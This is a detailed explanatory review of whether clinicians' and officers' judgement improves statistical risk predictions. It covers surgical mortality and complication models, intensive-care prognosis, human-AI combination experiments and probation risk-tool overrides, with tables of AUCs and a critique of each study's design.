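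More researchers have tested the original SORT, which doesn't include a clinician's estimate. Torlot, Yew and colleagues (2022), in *The external validity of four risk scores predicting 30-day mortality after surgery*, applied it to 53,395 operations at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and found an AUROC of 0.922. This is as high as the combined model's AUROC in SNAP-2, so testing a model in a different group of patients can change its AUROC as much as adding judgement does. A fair test has to compare SORT with and without the clinician's estimate in the same patients.

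In Perth, SORT also overestimated the risk of death by more from year to year, as fewer patients died. The combined model contains SORT's estimate and a correction fitted to patients from 2017, so it would probably need refitting too.

### A text message before surgery

Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition*, studied surgeons' predictions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Just before an operation, surgeons received a text message asking whether the patient's risk of complications or death was below average, average or above average. They answered for 216 patients. The outcome was any complication within 30 days on NSQIP's list, which ranges from superficial wound infection to death.

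The NSQIP adjustment prompted this question. In a 2023 interview on The Operative Word podcast, *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition*, Marwaha described the calculator's one-standard-deviation increase as somewhat arbitrary. Unlike the SAS, the rating used by Marwaha's team let surgeons say that a patient's risk was low. Surgeons chose "average" for 45.4% of patients, "higher" for 40.3% and "lower" for 14.4%, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023).

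The researchers built three models.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| NSQIP clinical data | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Surgeon's answer | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Surgeon's answer and some clinical data | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 |

The surgeons' 0.70 understates what they knew because the question, as Marwaha described it, was about risk compared with other patients having the same procedure. Suppose complications follow 4% of hernia repairs and 30% of pancreatic operations. A hernia patient with twice the usual risk has an 8% chance of a complication, while a pancreatic patient with a lower-than-usual risk might have a 20% chance. Surgeons who answered correctly would call the hernia patient "higher" and the pancreatic patient "lower", and a model using only those answers would rank the two patients the wrong way round. The clinical model avoided this problem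 because NSQIP records the procedure.

The combined model can account for the procedure, so its result matters more. But the two AUCs of 0.83 come from different sets of patients. The clinical model used 9,182 records, while a model that includes the surgeon's answer can be fitted only to patients for whom a surgeon gave one. The combined model also used only some of the clinical predictors. If dropping the others made it less accurate, adding the surgeon's answer could have offset the loss and left the AUC at 0.83.

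The researchers had good reason to limit the predictors, because a regression with many variables and few patients can fit chance patterns in the sample. They used the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors and removes some of them. When two predictors carry similar information, the lasso may keep only one, so the set it keeps is a poor guide to which predictors matter.

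A model based on fully qualified surgeons' answers predicted complications better than one based on residents' answers. However, the qualified surgeons' answers didn't improve on the clinical data.

The College's news release calls intuition an "independent predictor" of complications. In statistics, this term usually means that a variable still predicts the outcome after adjusting for other predictors. An AUC of 0.70 for intuition alone shows only that surgeons' answers predicted complications better than chance.

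### Surgeons and models side by side

Several other studies compared surgeons with models but did not combine the two in one model. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) found 27 studies of how well surgeons' assessments match outcomes. These studies included 20,898 patients in total, fewer than SNAP-2 alone.

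*Comparison of Prospective Risk Estimates for Postoperative Complications* (Glasgow, Hawn and colleagues, 2014) has one of the better designs. It covered 1,791 patients having planned general surgery at university hospitals in Utah and Alabama. After seeing each patient in clinic, the surgeon estimated the percentage risk of death and of several kinds of complication, without seeing the model's estimates. The surgeon also rated the patient's risk as low, average or high. The model was based on the records of 60,411 patients in Michigan. Within 30 days, 147 of the surgeons' patients had a complication but only four died, so the study provides almost no evidence about predicting death.

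Surgeons and the model often agreed about which patients were at higher risk. The rank correlation between their estimates was 0.66 for any complication, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The quarter of patients whom the surgeons put at highest risk had 55% of the complications, and the model's top quarter had 52%. On the simple ratings, complications followed 4.1% of operations on patients rated low-risk, 7.6% on those rated average and 18.0% on those rated high-risk. Treating those three ratings as a ranking gives a c-statistic of about 0.65, not far from the 0.70 in Boston.

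Of the patients rated high-risk, 18.0% had complications, while the model's median estimate for them was 10.0%. Much of this gap may come from using the median, which can be far below the mean when a few patients have very high estimates. Across the whole study, the model's median estimate was 5.5% and its mean was 9.0%. If the two differed by the same proportion in the high-risk group, the mean there would be about 16%, leaving little for the surgeons' extra knowledge to explain.

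Glasgow and colleagues also concluded from medians that both surgeons and the model generally underestimated complications. But the model's mean estimate of 9.0% was slightly above the observed rate of 8.2%, and the surgeons' mean estimate of 7.7% was slightly below it. The errors varied more by type of operation.

| Operation | Patients | Model's mean estimate | Surgeons' mean estimate | Had a complication |
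|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus and stomach | 316 | 9.3% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Liver, pancreas and bile ducts | 191 | 27.0% | 19.4% | 16.2% |
| Colon and rectum | 329 | 12.5% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| Hernia | 441 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Gallbladder removal | 210 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

For the first two groups, the surgeons' estimates were much closer to the observed rates. The surgeons were specialists at two university hospitals, and the model came from other hospitals in another state, so they may simply have known their own results. That knowledge is useful, but it concerns the hospital rather than the individual patient, and recalibrating the model for those hospitals could provide the same benefit.

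Emergency surgeons in Pittsburgh also matched the models at predicting death. *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates of 17 fully qualified surgeons with those of the NSQIP calculator and POTTER, a machine-learning tool for emergency surgery. The surgeons estimated the percentage risk of several outcomes before operating on 150 patients, 23 of whom died. Most surgeons at the hospital did not routinely use risk calculators.

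| Outcome within 30 days | Surgeons | POTTER | NSQIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.815 |
| Kidney failure | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| More than 48 hours on a ventilator | 0.874 | 0.876 | – |
| Infection inside the abdomen | 0.514 | 0.625 | – |

(These are c-statistics from the results section. The abstract attaches the kidney-failure figures to ventilation.)

With 23 deaths, a c-statistic of about 0.84 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the study could not detect a modest difference between the surgeons and the tools. The kidney-failure result looks better for the surgeons but is based on only 14 cases. For abdominal infection, their estimates were hardly better than chance.

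Equal c-statistics don't show whether combining the surgeons' estimates with the calculators' would improve prediction. Combining them would gain little if both used the same facts, but could help a great deal if they used different ones. Huckaby and colleagues found that surgeons gave higher risks to patients who were older, had sepsis or had abnormal blood results, which suggests some overlap. They also mention facts that the calculators may miss, such as a delay before the patient reached the hospital and complications specific to transplant patients. Measuring how much these facts contributed would require a combined model.

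Surgeons and models can also make opposite errors. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, three surgeons ranked patients by risk about as well as an existing model did, but the model predicted too many complications and all three surgeons predicted too few. Averaging any surgeon's estimates with the model's would have given a total closer to the observed number than the model's total, even if the surgeon had no information the model lacked.

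Glasgow and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,077 patients in which surgeons predicted a complication rate of 32.1%, close to the observed 29.5%, while a model predicted 46.4%. But the surgeons gave their estimates after the operation, when they had seen the patient's organs and knew how the surgery had gone. Estimates made then cannot inform the decision to operate or the patient's consent. In the podcast, Marwaha's co-author Gabriel Brat said their own preliminary results also suggested that surgeons understand a patient's risk better after operating.

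### Letting surgeons revise after seeing the algorithm

Researchers working on MySurgeryRisk, a University of Florida algorithm, collected two judgements per patient rather than the one collected in the studies so far. According to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*, the original version used 285 variables from the records of 51,457 patients, and Brennan and colleagues compared it with doctors' predictions in a follow-up study.

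A later study, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, gave surgeons the algorithm's estimates in a phone app. Surgeons made their own predictions for 193 cases before seeing the algorithm's. In 100 of those cases, they then looked at its prediction and made a new one. The app showed the three facts that contributed most to each risk, so surgeons could check whether the algorithm had accounted for their concerns.

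The surgeons' initial predictions were much more accurate for some outcomes than for others. Their AUROC was 0.60 for blood clots and 0.62 for heart complications, but 0.92 for wound complications and for a long stay in intensive care. The algorithm predicted blood clots significantly better than the surgeons did. This variation between outcomes is a further reason to doubt an adjustment like the SAS, which applies one judgement to every outcome.

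Recording the surgeon's first prediction separately is useful because the algorithm has not yet influenced it. The revised prediction shows how well surgeons combine their own judgement with the algorithm's estimate. A combined model gives the two sources fixed weights, while a surgeon may rely heavily on the algorithm for one patient and ignore it for the next.

*MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, a 2026 paper by the algorithm's developers, proposes that a high-risk result should automatically prompt steps such as nutritional support or a consultation with a specialist in older patients' care. If those steps work, fewer of the flagged patients will have complications, which will make later comparisons of surgeons' predictions with the algorithm's harder to interpret.

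### Why the two combined models gave different answers

The studies in SNAP-2's hospitals and in Boston differ in almost every feature that could matter.

| | Wong and colleagues | Marwaha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Surgical and anaesthetic team | Individual surgeons, including residents |
| Question | Risk of death, in six ranges | Risk compared with average, in three levels |
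| Outcome | Death in hospital within 30 days | Any complication within 30 days |
| Patients with a judgement | 17,845 | 216 |
| Model | SORT, six predictors | Selected NSQIP predictors |
| AUROC without and with judgement | 0.900 and 0.920 | 0.83 and 0.83 |

Sample size is the best-supported explanation. The confidence interval for the Boston combined model's AUC extends 0.06 on either side of 0.83, which is three times the gain that SNAP-2 found. The same gain in Boston would have produced an AUC of 0.85, well inside the interval, and a small loss would also have fallen inside it. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, because the Boston study was too small to detect or rule out the small improvement that SNAP-2 found.

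How much judgement adds probably also depends on the outcome being predicted. "Any complication" combines events with different causes, and a surgeon who foresees one may not foresee another. The results from Pittsburgh and Florida show that surgeons predict some outcomes much better than others. They don't show where judgement adds most to a model, which would require combined models for several outcomes in the same patients.

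Clinicians may have less to add when a model already includes more information about the patient. SORT's six predictors omit most of a patient's specific illnesses, and Wong and colleagues suggest that teams considered how severe those illnesses were, along with frailty, motivation and the technical difficulty of the operation. NSQIP records many more illnesses. Consistent with this explanation, Davenport and colleagues found that adding ASA class to 59 other risk factors did not significantly improve the prediction of death. But more inputs don't always improve predictions. In SNAP-2, P-POSSUM predicted death no better than SORT, even though it also uses blood tests. To test the explanation, researchers would have to add the same judgements to a model with few predictors and to one with many.

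The effect of the question's form is harder to assess. Six ranges can carry more information than three levels, and a percentage can carry more still. The SNAP-2 question also let teams include the risk of the procedure itself. That would help when their judgement is used alone, but should matter less when it is added to a model that already accounts for the procedure.

A team's estimates may also vary less than one surgeon's, but neither study compared teams with individuals. Marwaha said he and his colleagues routinely consult the NSQIP calculator, so some surgeons in Boston may have looked at it before answering. If so, their answers would have repeated some of the information already in the clinical model.

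### The adjustment itself remains untested

No published study appears to have recorded the SAS settings that surgeons chose for their own patients before surgery and compared the adjusted estimates with outcomes. A 2015 review, *Assessing the risk*, cited only the developers' statement that they had no quantitative evidence that the adjustment improved accuracy. The Boston study comes closest, but it used a slightly different question and set the weight of the answer by regression.

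In the podcast, Marwaha said the results suggest that the adjustment has "minimal to no statistical value". The data don't establish this, because the interval includes a useful gain. But if judgement added nothing in Boston, the SAS would make risk estimates worse there, because the calculator raises the estimate by the full step each time a surgeon chooses SAS 2. A regression can instead give an uninformative answer a weight of zero.

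The positive result from SNAP-2 doesn't support the SAS either. The teams estimated absolute risk, and the regression could use their estimates to lower a predicted risk as well as raise it. A surgeon using the SAS has the harder task of judging how much risk the calculator has left out. Doing this well requires knowing what the calculator already includes, and neither study tested whether surgeons know this.

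## Does clinicians' judgement add to models in other parts of medicine?

More than twenty years before SNAP-2, American researchers combined doctors' estimates with a model's for much sicker patients and found a similar gain. Later studies in intensive care and on hospital wards have mostly found the same, as long as a formula combines the estimates. Results are much less consistent when people see a computer's answer and decide how far to trust it.

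### Seriously ill patients in hospital

In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) used data from 4,301 patients at five American academic hospitals to build a model predicting whether seriously ill adults in hospital would survive for 180 days. The model used diagnosis, age, any cancer, neurological function, the number of days already spent in hospital and 11 physiological measurements taken on the third day of the study. The researchers interviewed the patients' doctors on the same day. According to a commentary by a SUPPORT investigator on CancerNetwork, the doctors estimated each patient's chances of surviving for two and six months.

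In a further 4,028 patients, the model's AUC was 0.78. The doctors ranked patients equally well, though the model was slightly better calibrated. Combining the model with the doctors' judgement raised the AUC to 0.82.

In SUPPORT, the combination removed about 18% of the model's ranking errors (0.04 of the 0.22 by which the model fell short of a perfect AUC). In SNAP-2, adding the team's judgement to SORT raised the AUC from 0.900 to 0.920, which removed 20% of SORT's ranking errors. The absolute gain was twice as large in SUPPORT because its model left more errors to correct.

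If the doctors had only repeated the model's information, the combined AUC would have stayed at 0.78. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, it would have reached about 0.86, assuming that scores follow a bell curve both among patients who died and among those who survived. The actual figure is halfway between, so the doctors seem to have shared much of the model's information but not all of it.

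Knaus and colleagues compared the doctors with the model only in the second group of patients, so they probably used that group both to weight the two estimates and to test the combination. This should have exaggerated the result very little, because there were 4,028 patients and only a few weights to estimate.

The CancerNetwork commentary also questions the common claim that doctors' prognoses are substantially and systematically too optimistic. Even where they are, the optimism matters little in a model that combines doctors' estimates with its own. If every doctor overstated the odds of survival twofold, the regression's constant would correct for the error, and the doctors' ranking of patients would still improve the prediction. But if a doctor replaced the model's estimate with their own, the patient would be given the overly optimistic one.

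*Prediction of Survival for Older Hospitalized Patients* hints at what doctors might be adding. Its model had an AUC of 0.74, or 0.73 after a correction for testing it on the patients used to build it. Counting a patient's other illnesses did not improve the model, but adding the doctor's estimate of the prognosis did. The doctors must have been doing more than noticing which patients had many illnesses.

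The doctor's impression of what the patient wanted also improved the prediction, although the patient's own preference about the general approach to care did not. This may have more to do with treatment than with the doctor's insight. A doctor who believes that a patient wants comfort may treat the patient less intensively, and the patient may then die sooner.

### Intensive care

Doctors in intensive care have often predicted deaths at least as well as the severity scores available to them. These scores give points for abnormal measurements, age and chronic illness. In *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared the scores with doctors' predictions in the first 24 hours after admission. Across seven of the studies, the pooled AUC was 0.85 for the doctors and 0.63 for the scores.

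The real gap is probably smaller. The review also used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that patients who died had been predicted to die, divided by the same odds for patients who survived. In the seven studies, the doctors' ratio was 5.5 times the scores' (12.43 compared with 2.25), but across all 12 studies it was only 1.9 times as high. The scores also did much better than 0.63 in most of the comparisons collected in *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*.

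| Setting | Patients | Model | Model's AUROC | Doctors' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, US, 1988 | 366 | APACHE II | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Intensive care and wards, US, 1989 | 523 | APACHE II | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Intensive care, US, 1989 | 215 | APACHE II | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Intensive care, Germany, 2004 | 412 | SAPS II | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Emergency sepsis, Netherlands, 2017 | 193 | qSOFA | 0.85 | 0.86 |
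| Emergency sepsis, US, 2020 | 405 | qSOFA | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Medical wards, US, 2019 | 1,874 | Early-warning score | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The doctors' largest advantage was over qSOFA in the American sepsis study. qSOFA uses only three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness), so doctors have plenty of other information to add. In the Dutch study qSOFA did almost as well as the doctors, but only about eight patients died, so those figures are very uncertain. Patrício, Marques and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting hospital mortality*, found a higher figure for SAPS II (0.84) than for consultants (0.77) among 72 intensive care patients in Portugal, but again the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

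APACHE II dates from 1985 and SAPS II from 1993, so these comparisons are weak evidence about how doctors would compare with a current machine-learning model that uses far more of the patient's record.

Predictions in intensive care can also be self-fulfilling, the reverse of what happens when a worried surgical team takes extra precautions. A doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend withdrawing life support, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right.

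*The simple observational critical care studies* (Cox, Onrust and colleagues, 2021) cites an American study of 303 patients that tested whether clinicians' judgement adds anything to a severity score. Between the patients' third and sixth days in intensive care, their doctors and nurses predicted several outcomes, answering yes or no and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Adding these answers to a model that already included a severity score and the patient's other illnesses significantly improved its discrimination for death in hospital, death within six months and whether the patient would return home.

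The doctors predicted death within six months better when they were confident. The c-statistic was 0.90 for the 41% of patients whose predictions they were confident about, and 0.70 for the rest. They may only have been confident about easy cases, which the severity score would also have predicted correctly. But if doctors can tell when their judgement is reliable, a tool could give more weight to the judgements they are sure of. With the NSQIP adjustment, surgeons indicate how much higher they think the risk is, but not how sure they are.

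For each new intensive care patient at a Dutch hospital, Cox and colleagues asked a student, a nurse and a doctor to predict independently whether the patient would survive the hospital stay. All three answered within three hours of admission. Each group predicted too few deaths. The students expected 11% of patients to die, the nurses 15% and the doctors 17%, but 22% died.

The AUROC was 0.61 for the students, 0.62 for the nurses and 0.68 for the doctors. Counting how many of the three expected the patient to die gave an AUROC of 0.70. The odds of death were 2.4 times as high with each additional prediction of death, so a patient whom all three expected to die had about 14 times the odds of one whom all three expected to live.

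Some of that small improvement probably comes from the scale, because a count from 0 to 3 leaves fewer patients tied than a yes-or-no answer does. For the same reason, a yes-or-no judgement is at a disadvantage when compared with a severity score that has dozens of levels. Cox and colleagues had two such scores for these patients but did not combine them with the predictions.

### What ward staff notice but don't record

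Clinicians can add most when they see something that is not in the record. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* lists signs that nurses observe at the bedside but hospital records capture inconsistently, including agitation, difficulty speaking and uncontrolled pain. The researchers trained a model on pages, the short messages that hospital staff send one another, to recover some of this information.

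The model alone performed modestly compared with the Epic Deterioration Index, a warning score built into a widely used records system. But their predictions were only moderately correlated, and combining them worked better than using either one.

The researchers took this as a sign that clinical intuition matters. But the messages also contain facts such as a falling blood pressure or a laboratory result, and a clinician asking for help may be describing a deterioration that has already begun. The result is good evidence that the messages contain useful information, but weaker evidence that this information comes from intuition.

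*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind CONCERN, the system that infers nurses' worry from their record-keeping. The study used intensive care records from 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours in advance. In the table, "deteriorated" means the patient died or had a cardiac arrest.

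| Information used | AUROC | Patients who deteriorated that the model flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

The proportion of warnings that were correct was more than twice as high with both kinds of information as with the vital-sign score alone. But the nurses' behaviour may not account for all of the gain. The vital-sign score used its standard points and a fixed threshold, while the combined model learned new weights for the score's components. Reweighting the vital signs might have improved the predictions even without the nurses' data.

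How often nurses take readings is also an imperfect measure of their worry. In intensive care, it depends partly on the patient's treatment and the doctors' orders. A nurse who records a blood pressure every 15 minutes because a drug requires it may not be worried.

Even if the reported improvement is accurate, it is modest compared with the 35.6% lower risk of death in CONCERN's randomised trial. Wan and colleagues note that training, implementation and the design of the display may also have contributed to the trial's result.

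### When people do the combining

A surgeon using the NSQIP adjustment sees the model's estimate and decides alone how much to change it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person likewise made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

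The experiments used different measures of performance, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
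| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than alone. On average, though, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, because researchers learn which one is better only by running the experiment, and picking the higher of two uncertain scores slightly overstates the winner's performance.

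Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows both a gain and a loss. The tasks all had the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants could have scored 73% on either task by accepting every AI answer. By overriding some of those answers, they got four fewer right per 100 hotel reviews and 17 more right per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

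A formula would probably have done better than the participants on the hotel reviews. It would have learned to give their near-random opinions almost no weight, keeping accuracy close to 73%.

A simple formula might have done worse on the birds. Given only the two answers, it would generally have used the person's when they differed, since people were right more often, and so scored about 81%. The participants reached 90%, presumably because they knew which birds they were unsure of. To match them, a formula would need a measure of each person's confidence, such as the rating from 1 to 5 that the American intensive care researchers asked for.

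People in these two tasks had no private information, because the AI had the same text or picture. A clinician often has some, as the doctors in the digestive bleeding study did, but that information must still be weighted correctly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented record of outperforming either alone.

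The meta-analysis is an imperfect guide to clinical risk estimates. About 85% of its results came from choices between fixed options, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. The results also varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. An average across such different tasks can't predict what will happen with one clinical tool.

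The experiments are also old by AI standards. If the same pattern holds for newer systems, then as models get stronger, people's changes will do more harm than good in more tasks, as they did with the hotel reviews. A clinician's case for overriding such a model would then depend more on having information that the model wasn't given.

### Learning when to depart from the model

People may have done badly in many of these experiments because they had no chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Participants learned the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the papers.

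The next table compares people using AI with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, again as Hedges' g. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Experiments | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

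Explanations were associated with worse results when participants got no feedback. An explanation can make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and without feedback people can't learn when to believe it. In three experiments with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them when they had informative signals to learn from.

Both estimates for experiments with feedback are compatible with no benefit. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

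Feedback is also harder to provide in surgery than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback, and deaths after planned operations provide feedback that is both. Suppose a surgeon performs 50 hemicolectomies a year and raises the estimated risk of death for five of the patients from 1.2% to 9.6%. If the higher figure is right, the chance that all five survive is 60%. If the original figure is right, it is 94%. The surgeon will most likely see no deaths among the five either way, and could operate for years without learning whether the adjustments were accurate.

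Hospitals could learn much faster by pooling adjustments. Forty such surgeons would raise the estimates of 200 patients a year, and about 19 of them would die if the higher estimates were right, compared with two or three if the original estimates were. But the hospitals would first have to record which estimates the surgeons had changed.

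## Are estimates more accurate after recorded overrides?

Probation services keep the kind of record that surgery lacks for the NSQIP adjustment. When an officer changes the risk level that a tool gives an offender, the file shows both levels, and police records later show whether the person was arrested again. Researchers can then compare both levels with the outcome, and on average the original has been more accurate.

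In SNAP-2, which used separate estimates, regression determined the weight given to the surgical team's opinion. With recorded overrides, a person saw the tool's estimate, thought it was wrong and chose how much to change it. The result therefore reflects both what the person knew and how well they turned that knowledge into a prediction.

### How an officer changes a risk level

An actuarial tool adds up points for facts associated with reoffending in past cases and converts the total into a risk level. American federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 items for a maximum of 18 points. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The level guides how closely an officer supervises the person.

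*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways officers can depart from the assessed risk level. A policy override applies to a whole category of people, such as those convicted of sex offences or those with severe mental illness. A discretionary override is based on the officer's judgement of one person and needs a written justification. A supervisor must approve either kind, and under official policy overrides should be rare.

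Many Canadian services use the Level of Service tools, which also let an assessor raise or lower someone's risk level. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, studied 15,744 offenders in Quebec and found that assessors rarely used this option, and did so mostly in a few combinations of circumstances. They concluded that assessors used the override because they saw a mismatch between the predicted risk and how the case should be managed.

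If that is right, some overrides aren't predictions. An officer who wants closer supervision for someone may have to raise the risk level to get it, even if they accept that the original level was accurate. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, from the tools' publisher, MHS, advises treating the problem rather than raising the score.

### The 2025 meta-analyses

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) reviewed 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC for those cases was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646). The overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance in ranking these people.

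However, an AUC calculated only among overridden cases can fall even when officers are right to raise people's risk levels. Suppose 7% of people at a tool's low level normally reoffend, 27% at its moderate level and 40% at its high level. Officers move 200 people up to high risk, 100 from each of the lower levels. Of these, 35 of the people from low risk reoffend, as do 50 of those from moderate risk. Officers were right that both groups were much riskier than their scores implied. Yet the AUC among the 200 falls from 0.58 to 0.50, because they now all have the same risk level, which no longer distinguishes the two groups.

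To rule out this explanation, researchers have to compare patients whose risk level was changed with other patients at both the original level and the new one.

### 259,571 federal cases

Cohen and colleagues' data allow that comparison. They followed 259,571 people whose first PCRA assessment took place between August 2012 and July 2017, and recorded who was arrested again within two years. Officers changed the risk level for 27,480 people (10.6%), raising it in about 99% of those cases.

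| Kind of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the sex-offence policy. Officers used it to put 93% of the people concerned at the highest risk level, so the levels barely distinguished between them. This reflects a blanket rule more than judgement of individuals. The discretionary overrides, which are closer to what a surgeon does, lowered the AUC by only 0.04.

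The overrides still made the predictions worse, and the arrest rates show how. Cohen and colleagues matched people whose risk levels officers had changed with people in the same district whose levels had stayed the same and who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds. The first column of figures below is approximate because it comes from the rounded coefficients of their regression for discretionary overrides, and the figure for the high level is the least certain.

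| Risk level | Matched people who scored here and stayed | People who scored here before officers moved them | People whom officers moved here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 6.5% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | about 17% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | about 27% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | about 37% | – | 21.7% |

(Each figure is the share with a new arrest within two years. Only 32 people moved by discretion had scored high.)

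At every risk level, the people whom officers chose to move had slightly more arrests than similar people who stayed at that level, so the officers may have had a little information that the assessment didn't capture. An earlier study of 58,524 PCRA assessments, cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level.

But the officers moved people much further than their information justified. Nearly everyone moved to low/moderate had come from low risk. Their arrest rate was 7.6%, and moving them would have improved the prediction only if it had been above about 12%, halfway between the two levels' usual rates. The people moved to high risk also had many fewer arrests than people who had scored high.

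Cohen and colleagues consider whether closer supervision prevented some arrests, and answer that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. This doesn't settle the question, because both rates cover the same people and the same arrests, so they had to match. A better argument is that the moves up from low risk would have been correct only if one extra level of supervision cut arrests by more than half, which seems unlikely.

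The few downward moves look more accurate. Officers used their discretion to move 175 people down to low risk, most of whom had scored low/moderate, and 17 of them (9.7%) had a new arrest. That rate is closer to the usual rate for low risk than to the rate for low/moderate, but it is weak evidence because so few people were arrested.

The officers' written reasons suggest why they set risk levels too high. Among discretionary overrides with a recorded reason, 25% cited substance abuse, the most common reason, and about 10% cited criminal history. The PCRA already scores both, so an officer who raises someone's level for a drug problem is counting it twice, as a surgeon can do with frailty.

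### Ontario

Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 offenders in Ontario. Assessors changed the risk level for 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of those changes were increases, although the tool also allows decreases. Override rates varied with the offender's gender, race and offence.

The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Wormith earned royalties from a tool in the same family and so could have benefited from a result that favoured the unaltered score, but the federal study found the same thing with an unrelated tool.

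Orton's master's thesis on the same data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), found one exception. For sexual offenders, whose risk levels assessors raised especially often, the adjusted levels were slightly better at predicting new sexual offences, though the improvement was not statistically significant. The adjusted levels were significantly worse at predicting this group's new offences in general and violent offences.

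Even so, it points to a difficulty in scoring these overrides. The tool predicts reoffending of any kind, but an assessor who raises a sexual offender's level may be thinking of one rare and very serious crime. A study that counts every arrest will mark that judgement wrong, even though the assessor may have been judging a different risk. The same could happen in surgery if a surgeon adjusted the estimates because they feared a wound infection and researchers then checked the adjusted estimate of death.

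For non-violent offenders, the thesis found no significant difference between the original and adjusted levels.

In most other studies, overrides also reduced accuracy, though by different amounts. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where officers changed 7% of risk levels and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. In a study of 204 Canadian youths who had committed sexual offences, assessors raised the risk level for 74% and lowered it for none, and predictions became less accurate.

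They also cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent that complicates the hint about downward overrides. Assessors in that study lowered 144 of the 237 risk levels they changed, yet the AUC among the overridden cases fell.

### Overrides guided by a second instrument

Static-99 is a tool that predicts sexual reoffending using only historical facts, such as previous convictions, so it can't account for changes in a person's life. A study that followed sexual offenders under community supervision in Canada, Iowa and Alaska found that officers agreed poorly about when to override the tool, and that their overrides slightly reduced its accuracy. But accuracy increased when officers based the override on risk factors from another structured instrument.

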